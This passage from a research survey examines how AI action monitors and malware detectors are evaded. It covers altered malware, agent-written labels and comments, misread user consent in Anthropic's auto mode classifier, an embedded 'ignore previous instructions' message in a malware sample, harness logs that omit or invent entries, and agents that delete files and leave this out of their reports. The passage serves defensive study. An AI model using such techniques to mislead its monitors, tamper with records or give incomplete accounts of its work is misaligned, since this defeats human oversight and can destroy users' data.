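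EMBER, a feature set and classifier for Windows programs, shows a similar effect. It dates from 2018, and academic studies still use it widely. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five programs that automatically alter malware. In one collection of 44,607 files, EMBER caught 18,750 before alteration, and 98.4% of those evaded it afterward. In a second collection of 34,327 files, it caught 25,204 before alteration, and 92.2% of those evaded it afterward. A newer classifier, EMBER2024, caught 97.6% of the first collection before alteration, and the altered files seldom evaded it. Most of the ten leading antivirus products they examined also held up well, although some of the roughly 70 products they checked were easy to mislead.

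The rates against EMBER are high partly because the study aimed to build a dataset of evasive files. For each original, the researchers kept the best result from up to six attempts, judged mainly by EMBER's score. Three of the six set-ups also used EMBER as their practice target. An attacker with one attempt and no access to EMBER would do worse. EMBER's threshold is also uncertain, because the researchers took it from tests of an earlier model and did not remeasure the false-positive rate at that threshold.

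Current commercial products may still be vulnerable. MalwareTotal, one of the five generators, had reported success rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. In Košťál and Jureček's tests, the generators mostly failed against leading products, but the researchers had to replace one of MalwareTotal's components and retrain it. They also tested the antivirus products through VirusTotal, an online scanning service where products may run with different settings from those on a customer's computer. A more persistent attacker who could test against one product might do better.

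The detector's design matters as well as its age. Li and colleagues tested the same attack on two Windows malware detectors. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a model that reads a file's raw bytes, but only 13% of the time against a detector that first turns the file into an image. They suggest that the attack makes small, local changes, which have little effect on a model that has learned to use an image's overall structure. The image-based detector failed every time against an attacker who had full access to the model and could adjust the image directly. Such an image may not correspond to any real program, so this result is an upper bound in the sense defined earlier.

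How much the attacker knows can matter as much as how well the detector works. In the three-layer system of Ponte and colleagues, the pattern-matching layer stopped about 75% of attacks by someone who didn't know its patterns, but about 25% of attacks by someone who knew and avoided them. The researchers also warn that testing one layer alone can make the system look weaker or stronger than it is. Another layer may catch what that one misses, but an attacker can also concentrate on the files that get through all of them.

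Some reported evasions may not be real attacks, because an altered file that no longer runs is harmless. Košťál and Jureček assumed that the generators preserved what each program does and didn't check whether the altered files still worked. While cleaning the data, they found that one generator had returned hundreds of files unchanged and, in more than two thousand cases, had produced the same output for different inputs. They removed those files, but others may be broken in ways that are harder to notice, so the true success rates could be lower by an unknown amount.

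Their data also contain a large-scale example of alterations whose side effects hurt the attacker. In the first collection, EMBER originally classified 3,001 malicious files as harmless but classified them as suspicious after they were altered. Almost all of the altered files came from a generator trained against a different classifier.

The doubt about broken files doesn't arise for an agent's label, because its wording has no effect on whether the command runs.

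### Whether retraining on attacks helps

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) retrained three Android detectors on feature-space attacks and, separately, on real apps that they had altered. They then tested the detectors on 100 altered malicious apps per attack. The table shows the share of those apps that the detectors caught, for a selection of the attacks. Where two figures appear, they are for two different feature-space attacks.

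| Detector | What the attack changed | Before retraining | Retrained on edited feature lists | Retrained on altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Suspicious calls and strings | 65% | 69%, 80% | 90% |
| DREBIN | Permission requests | 42% | 53%, 55% | 88% |
| DREBIN with a neural network | Permission requests | 61% | 50%, 62% | 88% |
| MaMaDroid | Arrangement of the code | 0% | 0%, 0% | 96% |

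MaMaDroid, which uses how the parts of an app call one another, gained nothing from the edited feature lists. DREBIN gained up to 15 percentage points in the first row, but less than it gained from real altered apps. The neural network became worse in one case. With 100 apps per test, chance could explain a difference of a few points but not the gap between 0% and 96%.

Berger and colleagues attribute the MaMaDroid result to how the attack changes the features. Moving code around shifts values from one part of the feature list to another, by amounts that depend on each app's structure. Their feature-space attacks chose and changed entries without regard to that structure, so the retrained detector was not trained on anything like the real attack. Retraining failed for a similar reason in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment.

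Li and colleagues had similar results in their Windows experiments. Training the detector on directly edited inputs didn't help against the attack on real files, which succeeded between 10% and 15% of the time, compared with 13% against the undefended detector. Training on files that had actually been altered didn't help against directly edited inputs, which still evaded detection every time.

Real altered files are better training material, but training on one attack doesn't always help a classifier detect others. When Berger and colleagues retrained DREBIN on an attack that hid suspicious code, its detection rate for apps with altered permission requests rose by 33 percentage points. The neural-network version's rate fell by 7 points after the same retraining.

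*REPLICANT* tested this limit by letting the attacker use code additions left out of the detectors' retraining. In the first experiment, fifteen rounds of retraining on the program's own evasions cut the success rate of an attacker with full access to the detector to 9.9%. The retraining also lowered the detectors' average score on ordinary apps, which combines missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8. The researchers then repeated the training with only half of the available code additions. An attacker restricted to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all of them succeeded 91.3% of the time.

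The detectors had learned to resist particular additions, and the protection mostly disappeared when attackers could use others. A defender can collect more pieces of Android code and retrain the detector, but to do the same for labels and comments, a monitor's designer would need training examples that covered whatever an agent might write.

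## Which of a monitor's inputs can an agent influence?

An action monitor may receive the user's messages, the output of tools, and records that the operating system or another organisation keeps, as well as the text the agent writes. The agent can influence some of these inputs just by writing a different sentence, but to influence most of the others it has to act differently or gain control of another machine.

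The table arranges published observations about nine types of input. The observations come from separate studies of different systems, so the table isn't a measured ranking.

| Input | Who writes it | Can the agent change it without changing the action's effect? | What a monitor loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and visible reasoning | The agent | Yes, though current models control their reasoning less well than their answers | The stated purpose, and signs of a harmful plan before any harmful action |
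| Tool-call descriptions, file names and code comments | The agent, except for names and comments that were already there | Yes, unless another program depends on a file's name | Help with long commands, and clues to what a file contains |
| Command text and arguments | The agent | The wording, but usually not the target | The action itself, while there is still time to block it |
| Order and timing of actions | The agent chooses them, and the harness or operating system records them | Often, unless one step depends on another | Patterns spread over several actions |
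| Tool outputs | The tool | Indirectly, by choosing the tool or writing what it reads | What the agent had learned before it acted |
| The user's messages | The user, or another agent that delegates a task | Not the user's own words, but it can influence what they refer to | What the user authorised |
| Operating-system and network records | The operating system or a network device | Some details, such as file names, but not the main events unless it can tamper with the recorder | Effects that never appear in the transcript |
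| Records held by a third party | The third party | Only the parts that repeat the agent's own text | A way to find missing or false entries in local records |
| The model's internal activations | Nobody; the model computes them | Uncertain | A signal when the visible text is missing or incomplete |

### Text the agent writes itself

An agent can freely change the wording of its explanations because nothing on the machine depends on it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and they seem to have less control over that text. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models largely failed to follow instructions about what their reasoning should contain, though they readily followed such instructions in their final outputs. Nothing outside the model enforces this limit, so later models could be better than current ones at controlling their reasoning.

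A monitor that doesn't read an agent's reasoning can't catch a harmful plan until the agent acts on it. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code has this limitation by design. The company says a different monitor that reads the reasoning would have to catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intent.

An agent can change descriptions and comments as easily as explanations, but it has less control over file names. Another program may depend on a file's name, and the agent names only the files it creates or renames. In the disk-space example, the user named the folder of family papers, so the name is evidence the agent didn't write. A monitor that ignored all names would lose that evidence. A monitor should put less trust in a folder's name if the agent created or renamed the folder during the session.

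The agent's text also appears in records that the agent doesn't write. An operating system may accurately log that a path was deleted, but the agent may have chosen the path's name. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI readers an independent log of the messages between a harness and its model, and most of what the readers cited from it was the agent's own words. Such a log can prove that the agent wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true.

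The agent also writes the command, but part of that text determines what the command does. The monitor can read the command before it runs, whereas a monitor that read only effects would detect a deletion too late to prevent it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* separates attempts from completed effects, so a blocked deletion belongs in the history of what the agent tried even though no file was deleted.

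A command can be uninformative on its own, for example if it only runs a script. Anthropic tells its monitor to judge the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier in the session, along with the command that runs it.

### Inputs the agent influences without writing them

An agent can influence a tool's output indirectly, by choosing the tool and its arguments and sometimes by writing the file that the tool reads. Suppose the agent saved a list of temporary folders an hour before the deletion and included the family papers by mistake. When the agent later opens the list, the tool output accurately reproduces it, including the mistake. A monitor might count this output as independent support for the deletion, even though the agent wrote the list itself.

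AI readers are poor at distinguishing an agent's own words from independent evidence. Dai and colleagues gave three models the records of coding-agent runs and asked what fault the agent had worked on. Each model had to quote its evidence and label whether anything other than the agent's own words supported it. The researchers then used a mechanical rule to trace each quotation to its author, generously counting all tool output as independent support. Even so, the models overstated the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that neither the agent nor the harness had written.

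Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its monitor because they are the main route for injected instructions. Without them, the monitor can't trace where the agent's information came from. For example, if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the monitor can't distinguish a name the agent found in a query result from one it made up.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* gives a general condition for when such a loss matters. Let $\tau$ be a history of events, $obs(\tau)$ the part of it that reaches the monitor, and $b(\tau)$ the correct answer. A monitor that is always correct can exist if and only if, for every two possible histories,

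$$obs(\tau)=obs(\tau')\;\Longrightarrow\;b(\tau)=b(\tau')$$

If two histories give the monitor identical inputs but require different decisions, no improvement to the monitor itself will let it tell them apart. It can block both, which stops some harmless actions, or allow both, which lets some harm through.

Adding an input that the agent writes freely doesn't solve this, because the agent could write the same label in both histories.

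The user's messages are the best evidence of what the agent is allowed to do. In Anthropic's tests, the version of its monitor that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

An agent still has some influence over these messages. When it asks the user a question, the meaning of a "yes" depends on the agent's wording. A monitor that receives only the answer can't determine what the user agreed to. Direct instructions can also be unclear. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action.

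Some "user messages" come from an agent. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs its monitor when the first agent delegates the task, while the monitor can still recognise the instruction as an agent's choice.

Records of approval raise the same problem. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching record. The log shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation. Even a permission from the server wouldn't show what the person had understood.

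The agent determines the order and timing of its actions and can often rearrange them, except when one step depends on another. For example, it has to read a file before it can send the contents. A monitor that ignores order misses any pattern spread over several actions, but a monitor that uses order can miss such patterns too. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, describes a detector that divides its records into 15-minute windows. In the detector's industrial test, the steps of the attack were 45 to 75 minutes apart, so no window could contain two of them.

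Filtering can also distort how the monitor measures time. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If the monitor discards routine diagnostic events before counting, an old approval appears more recent than it is.

A model's activations are the internal numbers that determine its next words. The model computes them rather than writing them, and researchers are still studying how much it can influence them. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An (2025) found that models could learn to control some of their activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports limited control.

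How much a monitor loses by ignoring activations depends on what text it has. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested monitors on 240 cases in which a small model had read injected instructions. The monitors had to predict whether the model would then make an unsafe tool call. Sinha scored them by how well they ranked unsafe cases above safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used activations scored 0.853, and one that used only word frequencies in the visible text scored 0.855. Activations were better for detecting whether the model had read an injection at all, scoring 1.000 against 0.908. They can also be used when the text is unavailable, but only by someone with access to the model's internals.

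### Misleading behaviour and false records

In their survey, Heinzl and Nissl distinguish shaping behaviour from corrupting evidence. An attacker can make harmful actions resemble normal activity, which researchers call mimicry, while leaving the record accurate. Corrupting the evidence may involve changing the dates stored with a file, deleting or delaying individual records, or taking over one logger, one machine or every sensor. Most detectors are designed to distrust the recorded behaviour, but they assume that nobody has tampered with the audit data.

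If an agent deletes the family papers during a routine-looking clean-up, the monitor can judge the deletion normal even when the log records it accurately. Protecting the log better would help only if the log had no entry for the deletion.

A record can also mislead by leaving things out, even if everything in it is true. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, allows only one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, SWE-agent rejects it and tells the model to send just one, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection in the record. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs with one model, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument. They also looked at 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, where nobody had tried to hide anything, and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

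Signing a log doesn't fill such gaps. A hash chain links each entry to the one before it, which makes later edits detectable. In 28 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent entries as it wrote its log, and the hash chain passed verification every time.

Zhao proves a general version of this limit. If a violation could occur without changing any record that neither the agent nor its operators write, then no sound rule can confirm from the records that every action complied. Proving a violation takes less evidence, because a single authenticated action without the required approval is enough, provided the list of approvals is complete.

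In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record. The harness is separate from the agent, but an agent with shell access may be able to reach files on the same machine, including the log.

Operating-system records are harder to falsify, and they contain effects that the transcript lacks. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, made two records of each of 4,047 agent sessions, a text record of the prompt, tool list and transcript, and a record of the requests that programs made to the operating system. They tested ten detectors on each record, using the same measure as Sinha. For attacks that secretly copied credentials into a log, the detectors averaged 0.586 with the text record and 0.976 with the operating-system record. But for an attack that only manipulated text, they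 averaged 0.906 with the text record and 0.703 with the operating-system record. Using both records was best, or nearly so, for all twelve types of attack.

Even the operating-system record depends partly on the harness. King and colleagues designed their features as counts that renaming would not affect. One was the number of different paths used in the temporary directory. Claude Code writes to that directory in every session, but another harness often didn't, and one detector's score fell to 0.662 when the researchers moved it to the second harness.

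A host record also doesn't include the user's purpose, so the entry for a deleted folder is the same whether or not the user asked for the deletion. Even establishing who did what can require several kinds of record. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) combined five because no single kind supplied all the identities its detectors needed.

Most studies assume that an agent cannot tamper with operating-system records, so the evidence for this is weak. Of 38 detector papers that Heinzl and Nissl checked, 28 assumed the records were trustworthy or put tampering out of scope, and none specified which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged. King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the same container as the agent. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it, though the attempt would appear in the log.

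Records kept by a third party are harder for the agent to influence. In another part of Zhao's constructed case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which a different team runs, delivered four. The gateway's log reveals the missing email but doesn't establish that the agent sent it, because a person could have used the same account. The company that supplies the model can also be a third party. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their own log exactly.

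A third party can record only what passes through its system, and it may not record all of that. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) write in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that "integrity is not coverage". They cite a survey of web addresses in which 74 downloads were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the tool's size limit. Each of these downloads may contain only the beginning of the page, but a signature on it would still be valid.

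### What it costs to change an input

An agent has partial control over most of a monitor's inputs. A practical way to compare these inputs is by how hard it would be for the agent to change them.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a non-profit research organisation, rates the robustness of intrusion-detection rules. Its *Definitions* equ
ates robustness with the effort an adversary needs to evade a rule, including time, resources and money. The lowest of the five levels is for values that are trivial to change, and the Center's *Observables Quick Search* puts file names, file paths and user names there. Command lines are one or two levels higher, depending on whether the adversary brought the tool or found it on the machine. The highest level is for behaviour that no version of the attack can avoid. A separate scale rates how deep in the system the record originates. These ratings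 are expert judgements about human intruders, and the Center too leaves tampering with the data out of scope.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a scale that grades a record by who could alter it undetected. An agent's own account gets 0, and a log that the provider controls gets 1 because the agent alone can't alter it. A signed log with an outside witness gets 2. The top grade, 3, goes to records from a protected environment whose code an outsider can verify.

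Changing a monitor's inputs can take an agent less effort than it takes a human intruder. The Center rates the arguments of an adversary's own tool as harder to change than the tool's file name, because changing the arguments means editing the source code. An agent that writes its own scripts can do that in seconds, so for it the two are probably almost equally easy to change. An action's necessary effect is still hard to change, because the agent would have to give up the effect. This difficulty matters only when the agent, or an attacker behind it, is trying to mislead the monitor, not when the agent has made an honest mistake.

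The way a monitor combines its inputs also affects how hard it is to mislead. If a rule raises an alarm only when both a file name and a command argument match, the Center gives it the lower of the two scores, because changing either one prevents the alarm. If either match were enough to raise the alarm, the adversary would have to change both. The reverse holds for rules that allow actions. If a reassuring description is enough for approval, the agent only has to write that description, however many operating-system records the monitor also receives.

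## Are AI monitors swayed by what an agent says about its own work?

Anthropic withholds its agent's explanations from its monitor because they might sway the monitor's decisions. The monitor is part of auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which an AI classifier approves or blocks tool calls in the user's place. For example, Anthropic says an agent might write "this target is definitely agent-owned" or claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its calls or the tools' outputs.

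In the disk-space example, the monitor would receive the request to free some space and the command that deletes the folder, but not the label "clear temporary files".

### How the two stages work

Many tool calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code doesn't check tools that only read or search, or edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It sends shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project to the classifier.

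In the first stage, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer, without reasoning, on whether to block the call. If the answer is no, the call runs. If it is yes, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Claude Code blocks a call only if both answers are yes, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

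Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The harmless actions came from its employees' real use of Claude Code. The overeager actions came from real sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. Anthropic generated the third set, data thefts, and disguised many of them.

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
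|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to about 40. With the first stage alone, the agent would be stopped without good reason on about every twelfth call, which would make it hard to work with. If one call in a thousand were an overeager action, about one in six blocks would be justified with both stages, compared with about one in ninety with the first stage alone. But the full system misses more than twice as many overeager actions and three times as many data thefts as the first stage alone.

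The 17% is about nine missed actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent unchecked, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. This limits the agent's trial and error, but the reasons give it more information than attackers had in the malware experiments, where they saw only a yes or no.

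### Misreading the user's consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misread the user's consent, as described earlier. In one example, it took "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a set of proposed code changes, as consent to forcibly overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. The classifier could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

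Withholding the agent's prose can't prevent these misses, because the user wrote the misleading text. The request "Free some disk space" is also vague, so a classifier could read it as permission to delete any large folder.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much vague requests contribute to such errors. They gave 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks come from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of its requests unclear, and an answer key lists what the agent may change in each. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allows it to delete only the user's own.

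Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions marked forbidden in the key, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The three classifiers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the benchmark's tasks are much more ambiguous than ordinary work. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs, so a monitor never received those rules and couldn't reliably apply them.

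The researchers then added a statement of the limits to each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. The miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8%, and its rate of wrongly blocked actions fell from 42% to 2%. The other two classifiers also improved greatly, though each still missed at least 20% of the forbidden actions. The researchers took the statements from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often aren't. The exact rates are also uncertain, because Claude Code's classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three passes over the original requests.

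The classifier still made some errors when it recognised that an action lacked permission. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway. In explaining nearly all of those 16 approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem either. For Codex and Qwen Code, a stronger model from the same company missed at least as many actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

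### Does a monitor do better with more of the transcript?

Anthropic compared three versions of the classifier's input. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked too many acceptable ones, so Anthropic chose the version that adds the user's messages. The third version, which also included the agent's messages and the tool outputs, did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision.

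That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. It also published no error rates for the versions it rejected. With only 52 overeager actions, a small difference could be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of tool outputs separately, using the same procedure with nine models. With the original vague requests, adding tool outputs barely changed the miss rate, from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated their limits, adding the outputs reduced it from 9% to 2%.

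The tool outputs helped most when a command contained only an identifier, as in Anthropic's example of "job abc123". A rule that the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs is of little use to a classifier without information about who owns the job. With the rules stated but no tool outputs, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% when the outputs were added.

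Withholding tool outputs therefore does little harm when the user's request is vague, but it can do a lot when the request is clear. The test doesn't show that including tool outputs is safe, because Yang and colleagues didn't put any injected instructions in the classifiers' input, and those are Anthropic's main reason for leaving tool outputs out.

Another experiment found that more context reduced harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a program that also destroys a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. When an AI approver received only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. When it received the full dialogue, including tool outputs, harm fell to 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the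 safe twins. Even with the added context, it couldn't reliably distinguish a dangerous program from a safe one.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. This result doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier, but it does show a limit of the design, since removing the agent's prose doesn't help when the command is exactly what the user asked for and the harm is inside the program it runs.

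None of these experiments isolates the effect of the agent's prose. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer. It found that AI judges credited an agent with substantially more successes when its written reasoning was confident, although its true success rate was nearly the same. The judges assessed whether a task had succeeded rather than whether to allow an action, but the finding supports Anthropic's concern that an agent's account of its work can influence the verdict.

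### Results since auto mode became the default

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan.

Anthropic published new tests with the August announcement. In the study where paid testers refused 143 of 1,053 planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%). It allowed only six that a tester had refused. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the test didn't include the ambiguous consent behind most of the earlier misses.

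Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. The classifier improved when given more facts about the repository, which suggests that the source of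 the extra input matters more than its length.

A test of prompt injection is harder to interpret. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no permission checks, so auto mode's classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The same attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, that reviewer typically does receive the agent's updates and tool outputs. The difference between 0% and 5.83% doesn't show that giving the reviewer this input is a mistake, because the underlying models already differed so much.

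### Comments, claims and framing in code review

Auto mode doesn't remove all the agent's explanatory text. A script the agent writes is part of a tool call, so its comments and variable names presumably reach the classifier. Researchers have studied how such text affects AI models that check code for malware or security flaws.

Some text contains new instructions for the model that reads it. A malware sample called Skynet, uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, contained a message telling any AI model that analysed it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message in tests. The attempt was crude and the malware looked unfinished, so its failure is weak evidence that better attempts would fail too. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that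 in March 2026 the company found scripts with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems.

A comment can also make a false claim, such as that a security team has already approved the code. A model that ignores every instruction in the material it examines might still be misled by such a claim. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested this with 100 short programs, each containing one known security flaw. Eight models reviewed each program without comments and again with comments designed to hide the flaw, while the executable code stayed the same.

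The comments had little effect. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 went from 93% to 92%. Across the eight models, the changes ranged from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of five, and none was statistically significant. More elaborate deceptions were no more effective. With 100 programs per model, the test could have missed an effect of a few points. It also used fixed comments, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by revising them against a particular model.

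Thornton advises against removing comments before review, because DeepSeek Chat, one of the weaker models, found 93% of the flaws with the misleading comments and 89% after their removal. This evidence is weak, because the difference between 93% and 89% could be due to chance. The model also found 89% of the flaws in the original programs without comments.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found much larger effects from ordinary surrounding text. They also kept the code fixed and tested eight models, but changed what accompanied the code. One version might name a senior security engineer as the author and another a new junior developer. Other versions reported that an earlier check had passed or failed, or worded the reviewer's task differently. For each kind of text, they compared the share of flaws found with the reassuring version, $R_+$, and with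 the alarming version, $R_-$, relative to the share found with neutral wording, $R_0$:

$$\frac{|R_- - R_+|}{R_0}$$

This averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author's reputation. The effects varied greatly between models. On C and C++ code, the author's reputation changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate by less than one percentage point, but an explicit earlier verdict changed it by 28 points. GPT-5.2 sometimes moved in the opposite direction, finding slightly more flaws when the prompt named an expert author. The task's wording had the largest average effect, and in an agent monitor the operator normally chooses that wording.

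The alarming text didn't make the models better at telling flawed code from harmless code. On the C and C++ code, where half the samples were harmless, false alarms rose almost exactly as much as correct detections. About half of the models' alarms were correct whatever the text, as they would be with guessing. Reassuring text acted like a higher threshold $\tau$, making the models less likely to flag any code, flawed or harmless.

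Making the monitor stricter overall would correct for this only if the effect were the same for every action. But an agent writes a different description for each action, so the effect can vary.

Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Thornton's programs were short, and ordinary code-checking tools could find every flaw, so the code itself gave the models strong evidence against the comments. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, the models could barely tell flawed code from sound code. An author's reputation also affected the models' judgments about twice as much for flaws that required reasoning about how a program behaves as for flaws with a recognisable pattern, though with one wording of the task the effect was about equal.

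A shell command often gives a monitor little evidence about the fact that matters most. The text of a deletion command doesn't prove that a folder is temporary, so the label "clear temporary files" adds a claim that the monitor can't verify by examining the command more carefully. In this respect, the label is more like the surrounding text in Shahriar and colleagues' harder cases than like Thornton's comments.

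Results also differ on whether a warning helps. When Thornton told the models to treat all comments as untrusted, misleading comments caused them to miss 4 flaws instead of 14. When Shahriar and colleagues chose the surrounding text deliberately to mislead, a model missed up to 97% of the flaws it had previously found, and standard warnings didn't prevent this. Removing the text is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it, provided the monitor can still judge the action without that text.

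### When a report leaves something out

An agent's account can also mislead because it is incomplete, even when the agent isn't trying to evade a monitor. Suppose an agent can't open a folder to check its contents, assumes the folder is temporary and deletes it. If the agent then says it freed 40 gigabytes, that is true, but it omits what the user most needs to know, which is that the agent never checked what it deleted. The same thing happened in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, where most agents carried on after destroying files.

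A monitor that reads only the final report can't detect an omission that leaves the report unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this with pairs of agent runs in which one run had a fault in its steps but both ended in the same reply. A judge that received only the reply flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the sound ones.

This would not have been clear from the judge's detection rate alone. In August, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, which might look like partial success. In October, with the same input, it flagged between 20% and 26%, because it had become less willing to flag any run, including the sound ones. A judge that received every step and was told to check each one distinguished the faulty run from the sound one in every pair.

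## Can a monitor be built so that added material only raises suspicion?

Most of the evasions described so far add material and leave the incriminating material in place. As Herzog and colleagues recount, Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 that spammers could get past email filters in the same way, by adding a few words typical of legitimate mail.

A *monotonic classifier* is one whose suspicion score never falls when a feature value rises. Adding a feature to an object can therefore only raise its score or leave it unchanged.

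### Why additions cannot help

Suppose a detector has flagged an object $z$, which means that $h(\varphi(z))\ge\tau$. An adversary then alters the object with $T$. If the alterations can only raise feature values, every entry in the new feature vector is at least as large as the same entry in the old one. Since $h$ never falls when its inputs rise,

$$h(\varphi(T(z)))\;\ge\;h(\varphi(z))\;\ge\;\tau$$

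and the detector flags the altered object too. It makes no difference how much the adversary adds, how many attempts it gets or whether it has a full copy of the model. Side effects can't help it either, provided that they also only raise feature values.

In the five-feature detector, features C and D each had a weight of −2. Changing both weights to 0 makes the detector monotonic. The malicious sample, which has A and B, still scores 5. Adding C and D no longer lowers the score, and the side effect E raises it to 7.

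The detector now flags some harmless programs that it used to pass. For example, a harmless program with A and C used to score $3-2=1$ and now scores 3. Raising the threshold to 4 would clear this program, but the detector would then miss a malicious program that has only A. Different weights wouldn't solve the problem, because a monotonic detector that flags a program with A alone must also flag one that has both A and C.

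The same conflict arises in real data whenever a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one. In Herzog and colleagues' Android data, this was true of 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 chosen strings, but only 3% when it used every string in the app. More detailed features make such overlap less likely.

### What the guarantee has cost

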